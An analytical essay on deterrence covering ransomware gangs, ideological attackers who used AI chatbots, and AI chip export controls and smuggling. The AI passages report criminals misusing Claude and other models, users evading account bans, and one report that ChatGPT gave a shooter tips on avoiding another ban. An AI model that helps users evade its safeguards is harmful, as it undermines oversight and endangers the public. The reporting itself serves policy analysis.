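Ransomware attacks rose again in 2026. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier (Coker 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). The security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone (Palmer 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*). These figures come mostly from the gangs' own claims, and gangs have reason to exaggerate. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks, but many victims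 say nothing, so the true number is somewhere in between.

Nearly 80% of the incidents handled by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, still ended without a payment in the third quarter, according to its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The average payment fell by 45% from the previous quarter to about $1.03 million, while the median rose to $400,000. By contrast, a survey by the security company Proofpoint found that 58% of British organisations facing extortion pay. Coveware's clients have expert advice and may be less likely to pay, and the survey may have missed victims who recovered quickly, so the direction of change is more reliable than any single percentage.

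Police takedowns account for some of the fall in ransomware gangs' income. They split the large gangs into many small ones, and Chainalysis notes that many of these use badly written software, which lets specialists recover the victims' files without a ransom being paid. Better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators also contributed, and nobody has separated the three effects.

The gangs carried on partly because their costs fell too. Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access to others. The average price of that access fell from about $1,400 to $439 between 2023 and 2026, according to figures in The Record from the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ. An attack that earns a third less can still be worthwhile if it costs much less to launch and the attacker has no better-paid work.

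The gang Cl0p shows how persistent criminals can be when returns fall. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang exploits one flaw in widely used business software, steals data from all the companies that use it and then blackmails each one. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, and that the gang probably earned tens of millions of dollars. By the fifth campaign, in late 2025, the method was becoming less effective. Yet Cl0p's claimed attacks rose from one in the second quarter of 2026 to 48 in the third.

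Ransom totals also exclude outright theft. North Korea's state hackers took about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, as Garcia reports in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025).

### Safe havens

Many ransomware gangs operate from safe havens, countries whose authorities tolerate attacks on targets abroad. Russia is the main example. Its constitution forbids extraditing citizens, and its police have seldom pursued hackers whose victims are all foreign. Tolerating these gangs does Russia little harm, since the damage falls on other countries, and the government can call on the hackers' skills or offer to arrest them in a negotiation.

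Under a UN cyber norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts." The norm comes from the principle of due diligence in international law, under which a state should make a reasonable effort to stop harm to other states from its territory.

The wording leaves a government several ways out, which Kastelic (2021) examines in *Due diligence in cyberspace*, a UNIDIR study:

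- An internationally wrongful act is generally something that a state does, so it is unclear whether the norm covers a gang that works only for itself.
- Governments disagree about whether a state must actually know about an operation, or whether it is enough that it should have known.
- They also disagree about whether a state must prevent attacks or only stop those under way, and whether the norm covers all of them or only those with serious consequences.
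- Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence as a legal duty. Britain and New Zealand were not convinced that international law had yet established one for cyberspace.

Because the norm is voluntary, a state that ignores it risks only criticism or retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats).

### Colonial Pipeline and REvil

On 7 May 2021 a Russian-speaking gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. Colonial paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 of them a month later, when they were worth about $2.3 million.

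President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang, which was a due diligence argument. In Geneva in June, he gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to cyberattacks. In July, another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and affected as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden then told Putin by phone that he expected Russia to act.

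On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 luxury cars. The FSB said it had acted on information from the United States. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

The arrests show that Russia could find ransomware suspects quickly when it wanted to, and that pressure from another government could persuade it to. They are weak evidence that the norm influenced Russia. It had troops massed near Ukraine and was negotiating with Washington over its security demands, so it may have carried out the raids hoping for something in return. Six weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with the United States on cybercrime collapsed. Russian prosecutors pursued the suspects over stolen payment cards, not ransomware. In October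 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court convicted four more but released them because they had already served their time in custody.

DarkSide announced its closure within a week of the Colonial attack, saying it had lost access to its servers. A gang called BlackMatter appeared that summer with similar software, and American authorities later linked the developers of both to a third gang, ALPHV. The attention seems to have frightened the criminals into changing their name, but they continued to operate.

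### Rules that criminals set themselves

Some gangs restrict whom they attack. The most durable restriction forbids affiliates to attack organisations in Russia and other former Soviet states, and much of the gangs' software checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian. The reason is the one Nagin would predict: a Russian victim can complain to the Russian police, who can arrest a hacker in Moscow, so attacking at home raises the risk of arrest from almost nothing to a serious level. The rule has exceptions, partly because outsiders have used the gangs' leaked ransomware code to attack Russian companies.

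Promises to spare hospitals have been far less reliable, and a gang may drop them after police act against it. The FBI seized ALPHV's website in December 2023, and the gang's administrator responded by allowing affiliates to attack hospitals. In February 2024, American agencies reported that health care had become the most common type of victim among the nearly 70 the gang had named since December. That same month, ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. Attacking a hospital in Ohio does not raise a gang's risk of arrest in Russia, so only conscience or fear of publicity protects the hospital.

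Gangs also have a commercial reason to keep their promises to victims who pay, but that reason is weakening. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data in 2026, and Coker reports that the gang then began naming MIP's clients to extort them too. Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group also exposed several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

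Police action may have helped cause this. A dominant gang loses future income if victims stop trusting it, but when a small gang cheats, most of the loss falls on other gangs. The ten largest gangs now account for less than half of all activity, a record low, according to Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026). If small gangs cheat more, victims will have even less reason to pay. Criminals also attack each other. ShinyHunters hacked Cl0p's website, according to Connolly's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (2026).

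### ShinyHunters and AI

ShinyHunters is a loose network that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of suspected affiliates who were using Claude. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

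These criminals had not hidden especially well. One French-speaking operator exposed a server's address and the credentials for several other tools. The same operator ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web address that imitated the French national police, which seems to show more contempt for the police than fear of them.

ShinyHunters members also face a higher risk of arrest than hackers in Russia. Moroccan police arrested a French member in 2022, and an American court sentenced him to three years in prison in January 2024. French police arrested several people in June 2025 over a marketplace for stolen data linked to the group. Yet ShinyHunters was among the most active extortion groups in Coveware's cases in 2026. Prison stops prisoners from offending, which Nagin calls incapacitation and distinguishes from deterrence, but other people in a loose network can carry on under the same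 name.

Criminals also use AI for fraud. Anthropic's September report describes a network of fake dating apps, and a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. In July 2026, security researchers identified JadePuffer, which they believe was the first ransomware campaign run entirely by AI. But Proofpoint found that ransomware gangs mostly use AI to prepare attacks, for example to write more convincing emails. Coker suggests AI may explain the surge in attacks in 2026, but cheaper access and the growing number of small gangs could explain much of it.

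### Does AI lower the chance of arrest?

Police have caught some criminals who used AI. In October 2024 Hong Kong police said they had arrested 27 people over a romance scam that used faked video calls to take about $46 million from victims. The same month, a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended sentence for creating malicious software with generative AI. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using ChatGPT to help break into a mobile phone company's accounts and sell the phone lines.

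Clear cases from 2025 and 2026 of criminal groups being convicted of AI-enabled fraud or extortion are hard to find. Trials take years. Prosecutors can also charge fraud or hacking without proving which tools the defendants used, so court records would understate AI's role even if convictions were common.

AI could lower the chance of arrest by replacing accomplices. The Hong Kong scam needed a staff, and the police could find any of them or persuade them to talk. Gangs have also lost secrets through insiders and leaked chats. A criminal who directs AI agents alone has fewer people who could betray him. Stolen access keys also help hide who is using the AI. But AI also brings in beginners who make mistakes, and an AI developer's logs may contain evidence that would not otherwise exist.

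AI can reduce offenders' risk of arrest by adding to the police's workload, even if it makes nobody harder to trace. Suppose 1,000 offenders each commit ten offences a year, and police have the staff to arrest 50 of them, so each offender faces a 5% annual risk of arrest. If AI lets each one commit 20 offences, the annual risk is still 5%, but each makes twice as much money. If AI instead brings in another 1,000 offenders, the risk falls to 2.5%.

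There is good evidence that AI speeds up offending, and AI probably also increases the number of offences. There is no direct evidence yet that it makes a given criminal harder to arrest. But police forces are not growing as fast as the number of attacks, so the chance of arrest for each offence is probably falling. Longer sentences would do little to offset this if Nagin is right that the chance of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment.

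## Can people driven by ideology be deterred?

Ransomware gangs are hard to deter because the police can seldom reach them. People who break the law for a political or religious cause usually live where the police can find them, so deterring them depends on whether they care about arrest or other people's disapproval. Research on terrorism suggests that more of them care than the stereotype of the fanatic implies. But most of that research concerns organisations, and AI makes it easier to act without one.

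### The argument that they cannot be deterred

In 2006 President George W. Bush told military cadets that terrorists "cannot be deterred". Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, collects this and similar statements from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Applied to individuals, the argument has three premises:

- They discount punishment. The political scientist Robert Pape argued that no threat can stop the many terrorists who are ready to give their lives. The penalty S in the decision rule is then close to zero.
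- Some want to be known, or to die. A trial or a death that makes the news is part of what they are after, so it adds to the benefit B.
- They reject the society whose norms they break. Its condemnation costs them nothing and may even please them, so the norm cost N is zero or negative.

If all three premises are true, governments can only make attacks harder or less likely to succeed. Sceptics often add that terrorists have no "return address", meaning nothing a government can retaliate against. This is a problem when deterring a network hiding abroad, but much less so for a person who lives at home under their own name.

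### What someone willing to die can still lose

Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that deterrence can work on people who aren't perfectly rational, as long as costs and benefits have enough influence on their decisions. Terrorist groups usually meet that condition. They rank their goals, and they took up suicide bombing because it had worked against democracies. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that some individual members may be less rational than their group.

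Penalties for early steps, such as training or buying materials, have a better chance of deterring people driven by ideology than penalties for the attack itself. A large attack takes months or years to prepare, and at the start its success is very uncertain. Someone who would die for a certain success may not be willing to start on something that will probably fail. Suppose an attacker values success at 1,000, and sees a 5% chance of it when planning begins and an 80% chance on the day. His expected gain is 50 at the start and 800 on the day, so an expected penalty of 60 would deter him at the start but not on the day.

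A life sentence is no threat to someone who expects to die in the attack, but arrest beforehand means years in prison with nothing achieved. The fear of failing may therefore deter such a person.

The evidence that failure deters is mixed. Wilner cites the memoir of George Tenet, a former CIA director, on a 2003 plot to release cyanide in the New York subway. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, reportedly called it off because it would have looked feeble after the attacks of 2001. People who want to be known can evidently fear humiliation, but here that fear favoured a bigger attack. In Afghanistan, according to research that Wilner cites, nearly half of all suicide bombings killed only the bomber, yet the number of attacks still rose. The Taliban often sent badly trained or mentally ill people, so its leaders lost little when an attack failed.

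Israel has tried for decades to convince its enemies that attacks on it will fail. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, considers this strategy relatively successful at keeping the conflict manageable. But it requires opponents who survive to learn that their attacks fail, and a lone attacker may act only once.

Groups can also be deterred by threats to their cause. Trager and Zagorcheva describe how the Philippine and US governments met some political demands of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed separatist group, and made clear that they would stop if it helped al-Qaeda. Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, said after its 2006 war with Israel that he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers if he had foreseen the scale of the response. Wilner takes this as evidence that a clearer threat might have worked. But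 Nasrallah was speaking to a country that had just been bombed, so he had good reason to sound regretful.

The statistical evidence on whether people driven by ideology can be deterred is inconclusive. *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) covers 28 European countries and reaches a conclusion much like Nagin's about ordinary crime. But its dataset contains filled-in values where the main sources reported nothing, and models that treat these values as missing show no statistically significant effect. Findings from one country may also not hold in another, according to *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025).

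### The approval of their own side

People who reject society at large usually still want the respect of a smaller group. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, credits Wilner with a model that uses this desire, called deterrence by delegitimisation. The goal is to undermine the justification for an attack among the people whose support the attacker needs. Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, recommend that the United States and its allies delegitimise the story al-Qaeda tells about itself.

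Even al-Qaeda worried about losing support among Muslims. In 2005 Zawahiri rebuked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, because his brutality was alienating them. Later that year Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims. The attack provoked such anger in Jordan that Zarqawi felt obliged to justify himself.

Wilner wrote in 2008 that al-Qaeda in Iraq had been severely weakened. Its successor, Islamic State, seized Mosul in 2014, published videos of its killings and attracted tens of thousands of foreign recruits. Extreme violence repelled most Muslims, but a group that needs support from only a small minority can survive that. A lone attacker may need only a few admirers online.

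### Aum Shinrikyo: a norm that failed

By the 1990s the taboo on chemical weapons was among the strongest that governments had, but it did not restrain Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement. In June 1994 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

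Aum's members still had consciences, but Asahara taught them that killing people who were accumulating bad karma could be a kindness to the victims. Many followers had cut themselves off from their families and lived in communes, so the people whose respect they wanted were the ones giving the orders, and refusing would have been shameful within the group. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who released sarin on one of the trains, later said that he had hesitated when he looked at the passengers, but he went ahead.

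Fear of discovery first led Aum to reduce its arsenal and then provoked it to attack. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that the police had found traces of sarin near its compound, and the group destroyed most of its stock and disguised its factory, but kept the ability to make more. When its leaders learned in March that police raids were coming, they had a small batch made in a hurry and attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation. The batch was impure, which probably saved many lives.

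### The jihadist dispute over weapons of mass destruction

Jihadists have disagreed about using weapons of mass destruction. In May 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published a ruling that allowed their use against the United States. He argued mainly that Muslims may do to their enemies what those enemies have done to them. The Saudi authorities arrested him, and that November he withdrew several of his rulings on television. He was a prisoner at the time, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what he believed.

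Others in the movement objected. Ismail Abu Shannab, a Hamas leader, said that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching. Islamist scholars had already criticised Osama bin Laden over the 2001 attacks because he had not given proper warning, offered Americans the chance to convert or obtained adequate religious authority. In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, a founder of Zawahiri's old organisation in Egypt, published a book from prison that condemned the killing of civilians. Zawahiri answered with a book that drew on Fahd's arguments for mass-casualty weapons.

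Zawahiri would hardly have written a long reply if he thought his followers would ignore the criticism, so the dispute probably did make these weapons harder to justify for anyone who wanted religious approval. But such a person can choose which cleric to ask, and there is no good evidence that the dispute prevented an attack. Al-Qaeda had tried to develop biological weapons in Afghanistan before 2001, and Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria.

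### The hacktivist has a life to go back to

Ideological individuals differ in how much they have to lose. Hacktivists often have the most, since many have technical jobs or are studying for one, but prison does not frighten them all equally. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacktivist group LulzSec and the guardian of two young relatives, began cooperating almost at once after the FBI arrested him in June 2011. His help led to the arrest and ten-year sentence of Jeremy Hammond, who had gone back to hacking after serving an earlier prison sentence for a political hack.

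The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report worked alone, using Claude in the spring of 2026 to target 42 organisations, including European political parties, think tanks, news media and the firms that supplied their software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them, and one theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined the stolen material with data from older breaches to build a dark-web search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

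The attacker exposed other people while hiding their own identity. They ran the campaign on stolen access keys and kept both the search engine and a separate site for leaked files anonymous. This suggests they feared being caught and took steps to reduce the risk. Stolen keys also provide free computing, so the attacker may have used them partly to save money. Anthropic did not publish a name or report an arrest, so outsiders cannot tell whether this person had a career to protect.

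If the hacktivist did fear arrest, a higher chance of identification would probably deter others like them, as it does thrill-seeking hackers. AI makes it harder to raise that chance, because someone who works alone with AI agents has no accomplice who could inform on them, as Monsegur did.

### The attacker who expects to die

Officials have confirmed that the perpetrators of two attacks in the United States in 2025 consulted chatbots. On 1 January Matthew Livelsberger, a serving soldier, shot himself in a vehicle that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May Guy Bartkus, who believed it was wrong to bring people into the world, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. He had used an AI chat program to research explosives, according to federal court papers.

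Punishment after the attack could not have deterred either man. Both apparently left records that investigators could read afterwards, which makes sense for someone who does not expect to face a trial. But those records also exist before the attack. If a chatbot's developer might report a conversation to the police, the user faces a higher risk of failure, which such a person may fear. This would deter only people who know they might be reported, and they could then switch to a model that nobody monitors.

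The evidence about the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 is weaker because it comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, rather than from Indian officials. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the organisation's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

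### Grievance and curiosity

Some people turn to violence because of a personal grievance, or because they are curious and someone online encourages them. They are often young, and their commitment to a cause may be recent and shallow. Early contact from the police, a teacher or a parent is more likely to stop them than a long prison sentence they have never thought about. Adverts that warned British teenagers against denial-of-service attacks worked on a similar group, though the offence was far less serious.

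In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack for an extremist cause. Police allege that he used AI in the planning, according to *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026). The allegation has not yet been tested in court.

The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people, shows how little an account ban can do. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not alerted the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), a Czech news report. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports an investigation's finding that the chatbot had even given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. No ideological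 motive has emerged, so the case only shows how a ban works on someone determined to attack.

### Biological misuse

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report all involve working scientists, most with links to a state, rather than lone extremists. They used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could serve either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They got around its ban on users in their countries, and one service that supplied access to researchers was running again within days of Anthropic shutting it out. Although the scientists hid from Anthropic, their own institutions or governments supported most of their work, so neither their colleagues nor their own police gave them much reason to stop.

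These scientists had jobs and reputations to lose. Until now, the same has been true of almost everyone able to make a dangerous pathogen, which may be one reason so few have misused the skill. That risk does not always deter people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before he could be tried and a scientific review found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If AI gave the same ability to people without laboratory jobs, some of them would have much less to lose.

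Antonia Jülich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram about its use of AI. That use remained conventional, but some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, so the deaths did not deter the faction.

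Anthropic remarks that users who openly state bad intentions are often unsophisticated. A lone extremist who asked directly for help with a weapon would therefore be easier to notice than a scientist with a plausible grant application. Anthropic also designed its filters mainly to stop novices. The report describes no such extremist, perhaps because few have tried, or because the filters stopped them and Anthropic thought the attempts too ordinary to describe.

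### What can be inferred from so few cases?

Totals depend on which cases are counted. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. That total includes mass violence without a political motive, and a link to a death does not mean that the death depended on AI. ICCT counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

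The cases on both lists prove that the threat of punishment fails with some people. They cannot show how often it fails, because people who considered an attack and gave up do not appear on either list. Those who were not deterred could be one in two of everyone who considered an attack, or one in a thousand.

Finding no ideological individual among the five biological cases is also weak evidence that there are none. Even if the cases were a random sample of all biological misuse, ideological individuals could still account for as much as 45% of cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is worse than random, because Anthropic picked the cases it found most notable.

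It is also unclear how much AI helped. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that the public cases available when it wrote, apparently in 2025, involved nothing that would have been hard to get without AI. The hacktivist's campaign suggests that AI helped more in that case, since one person did what would recently have taken a team.

That case also shows a weakness in the research on deterring terrorism. Many of its recommendations target the people around the attacker. Financiers have money and freedom to lose, suppliers can be prosecuted, and leaders, as one writer quoted by Wilner put it, are inspired by martyrdom "but not their own". Someone who can replace a team with AI agents needs few of these people. The remaining influences on such a person are the risk of arrest during preparation, the opinion of any community they still care about, and anyone close enough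 to notice a change.

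## What do export controls show about firms and smugglers?

An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Breaking one is not in itself AI misuse, because the offence is selling hardware, but the same controls apply to large manufacturers and small brokers, and foreign buyers have to work around them. Smuggling a thousand AI servers takes a seller, a buyer, a shipper and usually a front company, most of which American export law can penalise, whereas a lone attacker with AI agents needs few suppliers. AI chips also have prices and serial numbers, which makes it possible to compare profits with penalties.

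### How the controls work

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds. These include the best chips for training and running AI models, most of which the American company Nvidia designs.

BIS also controls who may buy, through an Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, sometimes even with ordinary goods. Like a Treasury sanction, a listing takes much less proof than a conviction. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send them anything that American export rules cover, and BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant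 risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips, but did not say that any of them had.

The penalties for breaking export controls depend on intent. A company can owe a civil fine even for an unintentional violation, up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is larger. Only wilful violations can lead to prison, with sentences of up to 20 years (Hart, 2026, *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*).

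The rules have changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The most powerful AI chips need a licence for China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the thresholds and widens the controls |
| April 2025 | The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to satisfy the earlier rules, also needs a licence |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
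| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for five more countries and limits the renting of chips to Chinese companies |

The H200 decision was the largest loosening. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026), the Chinese buyer must, among other conditions, have its own procedures for screening customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the product. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for that many chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list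 of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so nobody outside the government and the companies knows how many arrived.

Such reversals probably weaken any sense that selling chips to China is wrong, because a rule that changes this often is more likely to look like a trade barrier than a moral rule. A broker who smuggled H200s in the summer of 2025 was committing a serious crime. Six months later the government was offering to license the same sale and take a quarter of the money. The broker still needed a licence, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

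### Manufacturers redesign and lobby

Large manufacturers mostly obey the letter of the controls and design products to fit them. After October 2022, Nvidia sold China slower versions of its best chips, the A800 and H800. The 2023 rules covered those too, so Nvidia produced the H20. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research institute Epoch AI. When a rule sets a numerical threshold, manufacturers know exactly what they may still sell, and a legal market that large gives them little reason to smuggle.

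Nvidia also argues openly against the rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends licensed sales to China as a way to preserve American influence and says restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Lobbying is a cheaper and safer way to regain a market than crime. China supplied 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2026 financial year, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Illegal sales would put the other 91% at risk, because BIS can withdraw all of a company's export rights.

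When a large company does break the rules, the authorities can catch and fine it. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian company that makes machines for chip factories, agreed to a civil penalty of about $252 million. According to BIS (2026), the company shipped ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese customer that had been on the Entity List since 2020. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) names the customer as SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and counts 56 shipments. Together they were worth about $126 million, and the penalty was twice that, the legal maximum.

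Applied Materials' shipments ended in July 2022, before the controls on AI chips began, so the case is evidence about the Entity List, not those controls. It does show that a firm can be held liable without intent. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to its misunderstanding of the regulations, but it still paid twice their value. It must also audit its compliance programme, and the compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left.

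Some violations are not just misunderstandings of the rules. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, admitted in a 2025 plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university that American officials link to nuclear weapons research. Even so, fines fall mainly on companies with a lot to lose. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials owed 60% of that.

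### What happens after the first sale

Manufacturers have been less careful about what their customers do with the chips. When someone diverts chips after a lawful sale, the seller's liability generally depends on what it knew or had reason to know, so sellers have some reason not to ask where the chips end up.

Megaspeed became an Nvidia-certified cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later won Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars and spent a similar amount on chips. It needed no licence to buy them because it was a Singaporean company. These details come from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026),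 which summarises an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly continued to supply it.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, although no court has found that Megaspeed sent them to China.

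In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which an opinion article in CyberScoop contrasted with the later criminal charges. By October 2026 American officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators also questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

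Huang told the committee he could not be responsible for the companies his customers resold chips to. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, considers the Megaspeed affair a serious compliance failure at the very least, and wants customer checks as strict as those that sanctions law requires. Their dispute is partly about who should pay to find out where the chips go. Nvidia could probably trace them more cheaply than the government could, but it would lose sales by checking more closely.

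### Brokers and insiders smuggle

Smaller sellers have less to lose and can make a lot of money on one order. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. The network bought chips through people posing as the final customers, and workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, worth about $44 million at the roughly $25,000 per chip that its other cases imply.

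The largest case involves employees of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly falsified records and showed auditors dummy servers, using a hair dryer to attach serial numbers. One of the three, a contractor called Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

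The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the intermediary. The indictment alleges that most of them went on to China, and it values those that arrived in April and May 2025 at $510 million, about a fifth of the total. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man, Greg Lui, with diverting another $300 million worth.

Court records from a smaller case show how some alleged smugglers thought about the risk. In March 2024 one of them drafted a sales pitch that mentioned buyers in China, and his partner told him to remove every reference to the country to avoid the government's attention. When the first man replied that they had already shared the details with others, the partner answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Prosecutors later used those messages as evidence. If the records are accurate, the men knew they were breaking the law and cared about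 being caught but thought it unlikely, so longer sentences would have done little to change their minds.

A seller's own checks stopped the group before the police had arrested anyone. According to prosecutors, the group placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which needed a licence for China, and claimed that the buyers were in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Checks at the point of sale are deterrence by denial. However, insiders who know what an auditor will look for can prepare for the visit, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case show.

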